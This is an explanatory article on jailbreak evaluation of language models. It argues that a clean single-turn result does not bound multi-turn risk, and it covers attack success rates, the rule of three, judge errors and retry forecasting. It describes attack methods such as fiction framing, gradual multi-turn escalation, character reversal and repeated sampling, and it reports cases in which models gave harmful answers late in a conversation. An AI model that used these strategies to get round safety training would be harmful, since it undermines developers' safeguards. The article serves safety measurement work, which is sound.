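# What a Clean Single-Turn Jailbreak Test Says About Attacks That Unfold Over a Conversation

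## What does a clean single-turn jailbreak result report?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train the models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and a company that puts a chatbot on its website can add instructions about what the bot must not disclose. A *jailbreak* is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Known methods include role-play, encoded text and requests disguised as forms to fill in.

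Developers and outside researchers usually test a model's resistance to jailbreaks by sending it hostile messages, each in a separate conversation, and reporting how often it gives in with its single reply. *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report (Conley and Chang, 2026), calls this the dominant way of evaluating safety.

### Messages, turns and history

A *turn* is one user message and the reply to it. A chat model keeps no record of a conversation between replies, so the program around it has to resend the conversation each time. According to Anthropic's documentation, its interface to the Claude models is stateless by default, and every request carries the full conversation so far. When a user sends a fifth message, the model therefore receives the four earlier messages and their replies, in order, followed by the new message. The operator's standing instructions usually come first. The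 earlier messages and replies sent with the newest message are the *conversation history*.

Anthropic also offers a beta feature called threads, which stores the conversation on its servers so that the programmer sends only new content. The model still uses the earlier conversation when it answers. According to the documentation, a programmer can also write the earlier replies in a history, so they may not have come from the model.

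In a *single-turn attack*, the attacker sends one message to a model with no earlier conversation, and the tester judges the attack by the model's reply. In a *multi-turn attack*, the attacker sends several messages in one conversation and may choose each one after reading the replies so far.

### A single-turn test, step by step

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) set out every step of their procedure explicitly in *HarmBench*. It starts from a list of 510 forbidden behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that come with an image, ranging from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright violations. They based the list on the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and removed or altered behaviours that many people would want for innocent reasons.

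An attack method then turns each behaviour into a set of prompts. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 methods. The simplest sends the forbidden request unchanged, others wrap it in handwritten templates, and several search automatically for wording that works. One of these searches took about twenty minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to produce a single prompt against a small model. So a single-turn attack may require long preparation, even though the test scores only the resulting message.

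Each prompt goes to the target model once, with no conversation before it, and the model writes one reply of up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A *judge*, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether the reply counts as a successful attack. Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model to judge most behaviours, and for copyrighted text they wrote a rule that compares the reply with digital fingerprints of the original. They count an attack as successful if the target model exhibited the behaviour or clearly tried to, so malicious code that would not run still counts.

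The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempts in a given test that the judge counts as successful. Suppose a method has produced N prompts for one behaviour, and write c = 1 for a success and c = 0 for a failure. Then

ASR = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N.

A *clean result* is a test in which no attack, or almost none, succeeded.

The figure depends on the tester's choices as well as on the model. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum length of a model's reply could change the ASR by up to 30% under the word-matching rules that earlier papers had used as judges. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not always reproduce the success rates published by the attacks' inventors. One reason they give is that studies define success differently. Some count any reply that is not an explicit refusal, while others require a reply that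 fulfils the harmful request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of ASRs often do not support the conclusions people draw from them about which system is safer.

### AILuminate and its jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops benchmarks for AI, runs another widely used single-turn test. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's first full version, which has 24,000 prompts across 12 categories of hazard. Half are for practice and half form a confidential official set. Contractors wrote the prompts to imitate two types of malicious or vulnerable user, one who asks directly and one who knows a little about safety measures and supplies a misleading context. Several language models together judge the replies, and the score is the percentage that violate the written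 standard. The top grade, "Excellent", requires 0.1% or less, which allows at most 12 violating replies on the 12,000 official prompts.

AILuminate consists largely of undisguised requests, and MLCommons has built a separate jailbreak benchmark from it. Maple and colleagues took 264 of the AILuminate practice prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They sent each prompt to eight models, first in its plain form and then modified with known jailbreak techniques. Across all models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for the plain prompts to 18.65% for the modified ones.

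HarmBench and AILuminate both still appear to lack a multi-turn part. Ghosh and colleagues left multi-turn conversations for future versions of AILuminate. The jailbreak benchmark of October 2026 still treats each prompt as an isolated exchange, and Maple and colleagues place adaptive multi-turn interaction outside its scope. They say later releases may go further, but the plans they list for the next one are better human labels, a new judge, prompts from the official set and wider coverage of a list of attack types that is itself limited to single turns. In a May 2026 survey of the field, Conley and Chang still classed both HarmBench and AILuminate as single-turn by design. Researchers who study conversations have built their own benchmarks. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them. The same model can score very differently on single-turn and multi-turn tests.

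Maple and colleagues also checked their automated judge against human labels. It passed 16.4% of violating replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as violating. These rates cannot have held throughout the benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe replies would have reported an overall violation rate of at least 37.9%, about twice the rate it did report. The replies that people labelled were presumably harder to classify than ordinary refusals. Missed violations are the main concern when a result is clean. If the judge misses about one violating reply in six, a single successful jailbreak has a fair chance of going unrecorded, but several are unlikely to all be missed unless they share some feature that confuses the judge.

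### Three quantities and a code word

Suppose a shop instructs its website chatbot never to reveal a certain code word. Testers write 1,000 different prompts to extract the word, using every class of attack they know, and send each prompt once in a new conversation. A person reads every reply and counts a success if a reader could work out the word from it. There are no successes, so the ASR is 0 out of 1,000 and the result is clean.

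The result is the average rate of unsafe replies over the prompts the testers tried, and a different set of prompts may give a different average for the same model. In the benchmark of Maple and colleagues, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time on average, while encoding tricks and small changes of wording did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. A tester who had used only the weaker techniques would have reported a much safer set of models. The average also depends on how the harmful requests are chosen. Maple and colleagues kept prompts that had drawn an unsafe reply from at least two of twelve models, ranked these by how many of the models had answered safely, and had two people pick the ones that were easiest to transform. This is a sensible way to find prompts on which an attack has something to overcome, but because the prompts were not sampled at random,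 there is no reason to expect the resulting average to match the average over hostile messages in general.

Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreak versions than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues could not tell whether those models had recognised the attack, had failed to understand the disguised request, or had produced replies that the judge misread. The code-word chatbot's count of zero is also ambiguous. The chatbot may have kept the word because it follows the instruction however people ask, or because its developer trained it on the same classes of attack that the testers used.

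*Worst-case success* is the highest success probability that any attack of an allowed kind reaches. For a single-turn test, the allowed kind is any single message, including those nobody has thought of. It is a probability because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work another time. (Mazeika and colleagues removed this randomness by having the model always take the most likely next token, which makes a test repeatable but less like the product people use.) Write p(x) for the probability that the reply to prompt x is a success. The testers have estimated the average of p(x) over the 1,000 prompts on their list. Worst-case success is the maximum of p(x) over every possible prompt, so it can't be lower than that average and can be much higher. If a 1,001st prompt draws out the code word nine times in ten, worst-case success is at least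 90%, even though the test's ASR is zero.

Measurements do show gaps of this sort. Mazeika and colleagues tested 33 models and defences and found that every model had poor robustness against at least one attack, even if attacks had a low average success rate against it. They also trained a model to withstand one of the search-based attacks, which then succeeded only 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against a well-defended model of similar size. The training helped less against attacks that worked on other principles. Those models are old by now, but Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval let a program optimise its prompts against a model, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. They also write that an expert who adapted his technique to a specific model would obtain a "substantially higher unsafe rate" than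 their own benchmark does.

The shop's owner probably cares most about the rate of failure in deployment, the share of real conversations in which the chatbot gives the word away. This rate depends on things that no list of prompts contains, such as how many customers try to get the word and how often they try again after a refusal. It also depends on the rest of the product. Conley and Chang warn that their scores describe base models, not products with system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) or content filters, which can make a model safer or, if badly configured, less safe. Ghosh and colleagues also did not take their prompts from real users, and they say that the hazard categories behind their scores are not meant to assess the risk of actual harm.

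The failure rate in deployment may therefore be higher or lower than the rate in the test. A chatbot that fails on half of all attack prompts may rarely fail in the shop if few customers attack it. The chatbot with the clean result may go months without a leak and then reveal its code word many times in one afternoon, because a customer has found a working prompt that wasn't in the test and posted it on a forum.

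## Is every single-turn attack also a multi-turn attack, and what follows?

A customer who is refused the shop's code word can still rephrase the request, ask for something harmless first, or build on what the chatbot has already written. The 1,000 test prompts cover none of this, because each opened a new conversation and received one reply.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, trained a language model to write multi-turn jailbreaks. They justify the choice by arguing that single-turn jailbreaks are "simply a special case of multi-turn attacks". They treat any attack as a sequence of T prompts, where T = 1 gives a single-turn attack and T > 1 a multi-turn one. Their remark concerns which attacks exist, and drawing a conclusion from it about how often a model fails requires a further argument.

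### The argument in symbols

Fix one chatbot and one goal, such as the code word. A *strategy* is a rule that supplies the attacker's first message and, after each reply, either the next message or the decision to stop. Let v(T) be the worst-case success of an attacker who may send up to T messages in one conversation:

v(T) = the highest success probability of any strategy that sends at most T messages.

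For T = 1 this is the quantity defined earlier, the maximum of p(x) over every possible prompt x.

For any prompt x, sending x and then stopping is a strategy with at most T messages, whatever T is, and it succeeds with probability p(x). The best strategy with at most T messages does at least as well, so v(T) ≥ p(x). This holds for every x, including the best one, so v(T) ≥ v(1). Similarly, any strategy with at most T messages is also a strategy with at most T + 1 messages, so v(T + 1) ≥ v(T).

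Testers can't try every prompt. Write b for the highest success probability among the prompts they did try. Since those prompts are some of the possible ones,

b ≤ v(1) ≤ v(T).

*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to SEMA, contains a literal instance of "send x, then stop". Its attacker reads each reply and chooses whether to continue or stop. In some training runs, it learned to always stop after the first reply, whatever that reply was. The researchers describe this as a single-turn attack, although it came out of a multi-turn program.

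### What a success implies, and what a clean result implies

A successful single-turn attack also sets a lower bound on attack success in longer conversations, because all the inequalities in the chain run in the same direction. Suppose one of the shop's test prompts draws out the code word in 30% of tries. Then v(1) is at least 30%, and so are v(2) and v(10), because an attacker who can hold a conversation can also send that prompt and stop there.

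A clean result puts b at or near zero. It may not be exactly zero, since each prompt ran only once, but confidence limits account for that. With b = 0 the chain becomes 0 ≤ v(1) ≤ v(T), and a lower bound of zero holds for any probability. By this argument alone, the clean test gives the shop owner no new information about v(10).

Researchers met the same asymmetry in image recognition, where an attacker alters a picture slightly so that a program misreads it. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) points out that a successful attack proves the program can be fooled on that picture, whereas a failed one leaves open whether a different attack would work. Attacks therefore give only a lower bound on the worst-case error rate. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the usual attacks a tractable surrogate for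 the worst case. By switching to another family of attacks, they cut the accuracy of several then-recent defences to near zero. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about language models, stating that measured robustness is an upper bound on worst-case robustness because the testers' search may have missed an attack that works.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares the hypothesis that a model can produce some harmful output under at least one way of eliciting it with the hypothesis that it cannot under any. If testers reproduce the output with a procedure that raises a false alarm one time in twenty, the odds shift towards the first hypothesis by a factor of 20. A clean result shifts them by a factor of about 1, however many prompts the testers sent, as long as successes would be rare even if the model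 were capable. For harms that occur often enough, she finds that a clean result on a benchmark of a few hundred prompts can still support a claim about how often they occur under that kind of test, but not under every way of eliciting them.

### A chatbot that gives in on the second message

Even if one argument fails to establish an upper bound, a better argument might. A counterexample shows that no argument can establish the bound from the single-turn result alone.

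Suppose the shop's chatbot refuses if the conversation contains one customer message and reveals the code word if it contains two or more. The chatbot can easily follow this rule because it receives the whole conversation history with each new message. No first message works, so v(1) = 0, but any two messages do, even "hello" twice, so v(2) = 1.

Even if the shop's testers sent this chatbot every possible message, they would get a clean result, and it would be correct because v(1) is zero. The gap between v(1) and v(2) is therefore not caused by a short list of prompts or a careless judge, and a better single-turn test would not close it.

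Other pairs of values are just as easy to build. Choose any two probabilities a and d with a ≤ d and a < 1. (If a = 1, then d = 1 as well and one message is enough.) Let the chatbot reveal the word with probability a in reply to any first message. If it refused, let it reveal the word with probability (d − a)/(1 − a) in reply to the second, and let it refuse everything after that. The chance that a customer gets the word within two messages is

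a + (1 − a) × (d − a)/(1 − a) = d,

so v(1) = a and v(T) = d for every T from 2 upwards. With a = 2% and d = 90%, for example, the chatbot gives in to the second message about 89.8% of the time. By adding a further step for each further message, one can produce any sequence v(1) ≤ v(2) ≤ v(3) and so on. The single-turn result rules out only the sequences that fall.

The construction works because single-turn tests use only inputs with an empty history. Without a further assumption linking the two cases, facts about how the model behaves on those inputs don't constrain how it behaves when the history isn't empty.

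Nobody would build such a chatbot, and a model trained to refuse a request presumably keeps some of that tendency when the request comes in a fifth message. How much it keeps is an empirical question, and in some cases it kept too little. Feng and colleagues used SEMA-Auto to try to get instructions for hacking a voting machine from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The attacker opened by claiming to be writing fiction, and GPT-5.4 declined to give instructions but offered to help with the scenario at a high level. The attacker carried on, and the researchers' three judges all counted the final reply as a jailbreak. In the earlier SEMA experiments, Feng and colleagues report a five-message conversation that got a plan for a violent attack out of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open model. The last message looked harmless by itself and took its meaning from the four before it. Every rival attack they tried on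 that request failed, including three single-turn ones.

These are individual cases that the attack's developers chose to print, and they don't establish that v(1) was zero for either request, since some untried single message might have worked. They do show real models complying late in a conversation with requests that had failed in other forms. The artificial chatbot is an extreme version of this pattern. *SafeDialBench* (2025) attributes the pattern to the harmful context that a multi-turn attacker builds up step by step, which allows attacks that are "impossible in single-turn scenarios".

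*SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), criticises earlier work for describing multi-turn attacks as an extension of single-turn ones, because this overlooks that the harmful intent may not appear in any single message. This criticism is consistent with the inequality, though it may seem at first to contradict the special-case claim. Single-turn attacks are a subset of multi-turn attacks, and the survey is about the others, which v(1) leaves out.

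### What the inequality needs

The proof assumes that the two tests differ only in the number of messages. Published single-turn and multi-turn figures often come from tests that differ in other ways too, and then the inequality can fail.

*The attacker has to be able to stop.* Several attack programs can't. In the SEMA-Auto experiments, the older SEMA attacker always sent seven messages and another program, GOAT, always sent ten. This matters if the judge reads only the last reply, as in both of the papers by Feng and colleagues. If a chatbot reveals the code word in reply to any first message and refuses from then on, one message always succeeds, but a conversation of exactly two messages always fails because the last reply is a refusal. Feng and colleagues warn that an attacker who carries on after an early success may push the model back towards refusal. The proof doesn't require the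 attacker to recognise success, because a plan to send one message and stop is enough.

*The success rule has to be the same.* Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if the judge's score reaches a threshold at any turn within the limit. Under that rule, a success on the first reply counts whatever follows, so the attacker doesn't need to stop early. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) uses the corresponding rule for safety. It defines safety over k turns as the lowest probability, across all attackers who adapt to the conversation so far, that the conversation remains safe at all k turns. Because each extra turn must also be safe, this probability cannot rise with k, and the worst-case probability of failure cannot fall. The paper's calculated guarantees apply only to attackers who make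 small changes to a reference message, up to five characters in the main setting. The argument holds for any set of permitted messages, as long as the attacker may use the same set however many turns there are.

The inequality can fail when the single-turn and multi-turn tests define success differently. Suppose the single-turn judge counts a hint at the code word as a success, while the multi-turn judge counts only the word itself. A chatbot that always hints at the word but never says it would then fail every single-turn attack and no multi-turn ones. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, passed the same attack outputs to different judges and found that the success rates changed substantially, because the judges differed on how much partial progress counted as success. They also point out that some judges read one reply and others the whole conversation, which would matter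 for a chatbot that gave away its word one letter at a time.

Even with one judge, the measured success rate depends on whether only the last reply counts or any reply does. On HarmBench requests, averaged over five models, SEMA-Auto succeeded 82.2% of the time when only the last reply counted and 88.8% when any of the first ten did. Part of such a difference may come from the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of ten safe replies nearly 10% of the time.

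*The chatbot and its safeguards have to be the same in both tests.* Suppose a tester sends single messages to a bare model but holds conversations with the finished shop product, which has a filter that deletes the code word from every reply. The single-turn test may then find many failures and the multi-turn test none. Li and colleagues separate the judge from the monitor, the safety mechanism that the deployed product can apply. A monitor may inspect one turn, a whole conversation, or several conversations together. The inequality still holds with a monitor that inspects whole conversations if it was also running during the single-turn test, because after one message it has only that message and its reply to inspect. The starting history matters too, because if the product carries over notes from a customer's earlier visits, his first message today doesn't arrive with an empty history.

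*Both attackers must get the same number of conversations.* Suppose a chatbot reveals the word with probability 5% in reply to any first message and refuses every later one. An attacker with one conversation succeeds 5% of the time, however long he talks. An attacker who sends one message in each of 50 new conversations succeeds about 92% of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92. The inequality holds when both attackers get 50 conversations, but not when one gets 50 short conversations and the other gets a single long one.

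Even in single-turn tests, researchers have compared attacks that had different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack reached 89% and another 31%. The first got 392 replies per request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the second got one reply. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sent undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, 50 times each, with a setting that makes its wording very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success, which is close to the best result for an elaborate attack in another team's study. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of five multi-turn attacks changed once all had the same limits on turns, retries and restarts.

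### Why a measured multi-turn rate can be lower

Even when all four conditions hold, a multi-turn ASR can be lower than a single-turn one, as it has been for Amazon's Nova models. The inequality compares the best attack of each kind, but an ASR is an average over a set of prompts, and either the single-turn or the multi-turn set can have the higher average.

For example, in the SEMA experiments, Feng and colleagues ran ten published attacks, three single-turn and seven multi-turn, on 159 HarmBench requests. The table below gives the percentage of requests on which each of four attacks succeeded in one attempt, with success judged by the last reply.

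| Attack | Messages | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | one | 66.7 | 69.2 | 29.6 | 55.1 |
| Crescendo | several | 40.9 | 34.0 | 47.8 | 40.9 |
| Jigsaw Puzzle | several | 17.6 | 32.7 | 62.3 | 37.5 |
| SEMA | several | 74.5 | 70.6 | 79.8 | 75.0 |

ADV-LLM, a model that learned to add strings of text to a request, had a higher mean than any of the seven published multi-turn attacks. Its developers had trained it against a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B. Crescendo, which gradually leads the conversation towards the forbidden request, was at a disadvantage on two of the three models, Qwen and Llama. By default, Feng and colleagues ran it and most of the other adaptive attacks against GPT-4.1-mini, so the messages sent to Qwen and Llama were responses to GPT-4.1-mini's replies. On GPT-4.1-mini, three multi-turn attacks beat ADV-LLM.

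Llama-3.1-8B is at least as vulnerable in a conversation as it is to a single message, although its results for the published attacks could suggest otherwise. ADV-LLM's prompts succeeded on about 69% of the requests, so worst-case success averaged over those requests is at least about 69% for one message, allowing for chance and for the judge's errors. The same lower bound holds for ten messages, because an attacker allowed ten can stop after one. Crescendo's 34% is also a lower bound for conversations, but a weaker one. Until a better multi-turn attack came along, the most effective attack on Llama in this comparison was ADV-LLM's single prompt, even when the attacker was allowed a longer conversation.

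Allowing more turns can also lower the measured success rate without lowering v(T). Feng and colleagues trained versions of SEMA with limits of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 messages and tested them on Qwen2.5-3B. The success rate was highest at seven messages and lower at ten. An ideal attacker allowed ten messages could do whatever a seven-message attacker does, so the drop must come from the trained attacker. They suspect that the small model that wrote the attacks was too weak to plan well over ten messages.

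The choice of attack matters just as much with current models. Feng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, on the HarmBench requests. FlipAttack, a single-turn attack that reverses the characters of the request, succeeded on 1.3% of them, and four multi-turn attacks succeeded on between 0% and 0.6%. SEMA-Auto, which they trained against Astra, reached 38.4% according to the same judge and 18.9% according to another, both far above the rates of the four weak attacks. A tester with only FlipAttack and those four would have recorded near-clean results in both formats, with slightly lower success rates for conversations.

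Goodfellow's advice for combining attacks on image classifiers reduces this problem. He recommends taking the best attack for each test item and then averaging over items, because a defence that looks strong against each attack alone can be weak against an attacker who can choose among them. If there are 100 items and 100 attacks, each of which works on a different item, every attack has an error rate of 1%, but an attacker who can choose succeeds on all 100 items. In a jailbreak test the items are the forbidden requests, and the attacks counted in the multi-turn figure can include all the single-turn prompts with their recorded results. The combined multi-turn figure can then never be lower than the combined single-turn one, though it is still a lower bound on v(T). If the chatbot answers partly at random, a prompt that worked once may have been lucky, so Goodfellow suggests choosing attacks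 by their average over repeated runs.

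## How tightly does a clean result bound single-turn risk itself?

A clean single-turn result puts an upper limit on how often a prompt like the testers' gets through when sent once, though it leaves the risk in longer conversations open. Drug researchers use a standard calculation for the same problem when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then n trials all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean test has become a one-in-twenty event:

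(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the code-word test, n = 1,000 and the 95% limit is 0.2991%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the formula gives roughly 3/n once n exceeds about 30. This approximation, called the *rule of three*, gives 0.3% here. The rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods. The formula also works for other confidence levels (*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*), and at 99% the shop's limit rises to 0.46%. If one of the 1,000 prompts had worked, the 95% limit would be 0.47%.

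The limit means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, a test like this one would come up clean less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%, because that probability would also depend on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

### Which prompts the limit covers

The p in this calculation is an average of p(x) over the prompts that the testers' method produces. The limit therefore applies to new prompts written by the same people in the same way, provided the chatbot, its instructions, its randomness settings and the judge stay the same. It also applies to a rerun of the original list, even if the prompts on it have unequal chances of success, because unequal chances make it more likely that at least one prompt would have worked in the test than equal chances with the same average.

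The limit doesn't apply to a prompt that an attacker has searched for, because the worst-case success rate can be far above the average. With an average of 0.3%, three prompts in every thousand could work every time. The attacker may also try kinds of prompt that the testers' method would never produce, and the test puts no limit on how often those succeed.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, define failure probability as a property of a model and a distribution of prompts together. They used several small models to generate random prompts and measured how often larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave extremely long replies, which waste computing power. The estimates varied substantially with both the source of the prompts and the model under test. Overlong replies aren't jailbreaks, but the jailbreak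 rates that Maple and colleagues measured also depended on the kind of prompt.

### What an attacker gains by trying again

Even if the true rate were 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

After 1,000 clean trials, the rule of three's upper limit is the rate at which 1,000 attempts would almost always produce a success. A clean test of n prompts therefore can't rule out that an attacker with n attempts will very probably get through. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker's chance is at most 5%, testers would need about 58 clean trials per attempt (the ratio of ln 0.05 to ln 0.95), or some 58,000 trials for 1,000 attempts. The true rate may be far below the limit. At 0.003%, for example, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have only a 3% chance of getting through.

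The calculation changes if success depends on the prompt rather than on luck. Suppose every prompt has a 0.3% chance of working on one chatbot, while on a second, three prompts in a thousand always work and the rest never do. The shop's test would come up clean about 5% of the time for either chatbot, so it cannot distinguish them. A customer who sends one prompt 1,000 times has a 95% chance of jailbreaking the first chatbot and a 0.3% chance of jailbreaking the second. If he sends 1,000 fresh prompts instead, his chance is about 95% for both.

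Real models fall somewhere between these two. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to five open models. For each request, they compared the single reply produced by always choosing the most likely next token with 10,000 randomly sampled replies. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

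| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

A tester who read one reply per request would have called four of these models nearly clean. The chance of failure evidently varies widely between requests. Olmo complied with one request when sampled once per request, but for about 82% of requests it gave no harmful reply in 10,000 samples. For each of those requests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the chance of a harmful reply, but only for that exact wording. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

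A judge's false alarms add up over repeated attempts, as they do over the turns of a conversation. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe replies, about 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful reply within 10,000 samples even if the model never produced one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests many times gave a success rate of 100% when every reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 50% when the model Qwen3 judged the content, and 42% in the researchers' own informal reading. Much of the effect of repetition remained under the stricter judgments, so a single refusal did not show that the model would refuse the same request next time.

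In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) separated the effect of a prompt's wording from chance variation in the replies of small open models. He added random noise to harmful requests to make many versions of each, then sampled up to 300 replies to every version. In his fitted model, resending one version works about as well as making a new one for the first few tries, then brings diminishing returns. He estimates that returns start to diminish after roughly two tries for Llama-3.1-8B and fifteen for Gemma-2-9B. To use 1,000 attempts well, an attacker should therefore mostly vary the prompt.

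### When 1,000 prompts are fewer than 1,000 trials

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but prompts on a test list are rarely independent. Suppose the shop's testers wrote 50 templates and filled each in 20 ways. If all versions of a template succeed or fail together, the test effectively has 50 independent trials, not 1,000, and the limit is 5.8%.

The versions are usually only partly alike. Survey statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same cluster. With m = 20 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 prompts count as about 345 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 0.9%. A clean result can't be used to estimate ρ, because every outcome is the same. Testers have to estimate it from other tests in which some attacks worked, or cautiously count each cluster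 as one trial.

Running each prompt several times raises the same problem. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreak tests, runs 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and treats them as 5,000 trials in its confidence intervals. If no attack had succeeded, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 0.06% on the success rate. That limit is fair for the average over those 1,000 prompts, but for new prompts, five runs of each prompt may give little more information than one, so the limit could be close to 0.3%.

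Attacks written by people cluster by author. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make an AI agent send money to forbidden recipients. With no external check in place, the agents made 140 such payments at the contest's three middle levels of difficulty, and 67 of them came from attacks in a single contestant's session. With the check on, no forbidden payment went through at those levels, and Uchibeke calculated the limit on risk from the number of sessions, not the much larger number of trials. Uchibeke, whose company develops the check, deserves credit for reporting this less flattering figure.

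### Successes that the judge missed

When a clinical trial reports no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thorough its detection methods were. The same question applies to a jailbreak judge. If the judge catches a share s of the real successes, a clean test limits s × p to about 3/n, so p is at most about 3/(s × n).

In Uchibeke's study, one of the two judge models caught only 64.4% of the forbidden payments that the transaction records confirmed. With a judge that misses successes at that rate, the shop's limit would rise from 0.3% to 0.47%. This modest correction doesn't apply if the missed successes share a feature that confuses the judge. For example, a person who reads a thousand polite replies might overlook every poem in which the first letters of the lines spell the code word, and the test would then give no limit on how often such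 poems occur.

Biroli's human audit suggests that judges can miss many more harmful replies. On the same set of replies, one automated judge flagged 4.4% as harmful and another flagged 0.3%. In a blind audit of 500 replies, people agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. They also found harm in 3% of the replies that both judges had passed (confidence interval 1% to 9%). By these point estimates, most of the harmful replies were ones that neither judge had flagged. If the same rate held elsewhere, 1,000 replies with no flags from either judge would still include about thirty harmful ones. But Biroli tuned the noise so that the attack worked fairly often, and judges would presumably miss fewer failures in a model that fails less often.

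### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

The rule of three requires three million clean trials to exclude a failure rate above one in a million. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often models misbehave under realistic traffic, also loses precision for rare events. In several recent studies, researchers have tried to learn about rare failures from much smaller samples.

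Some papers extrapolate the effect of retries. For a single request with a fixed chance of success, the probability that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of this probability over many requests shrinks more slowly, because attempts succeed early on the easy requests and the hard ones remain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) starts from an earlier finding that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts per prompt.

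Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned such curves into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the success probabilities of the different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If ASR@n is the share of requests on which at least one of n attempts works, then for a larger number N

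ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α,

where α comes from fitting the distribution to the test results. If half the requests have given way after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, for example, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%.

In tests on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges, SABER used 100 attempts to forecast the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The ordinary retry formula, applied to each request separately, was off by 12.04 points on average. Its forecasts were usually too low, partly because it gives a request with no success in 100 attempts a zero chance of ever succeeding. In one case the true rate was 92.6%, and the retry formula predicted 77.2% while SABER predicted 89.4%. The ranking of the attacks also changed with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters did worse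 than ADV-LLM on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

SABER needs some successes in the test data. If a test is clean on every request, ASR@n is zero, the fit pushes α towards zero, and the formula predicts no successes for any number of attempts. The shop owner would get a forecast of perfect safety, for the same reason as with the ordinary formula.

From results on 100 noisy versions of each request, Biroli predicted the share of requests for which none of 10,000 versions would succeed. SABER's Beta curve missed by a factor of about 1.7 on the smaller of two Qwen models and nearly 2 on the larger, while his own five-parameter formula missed by about 1.2. A simple power law was off by as much as a factor of 20 in one comparison. Under stricter judging, all 10,000 attempts failed for up to 43 of the 400 requests. Fitting his formula took 300 replies to each of the 100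 versions, or 30,000 per request, which is more than the 10,000 needed to test directly. The result is therefore better evidence about the shape of the curve than about how little testing is enough.

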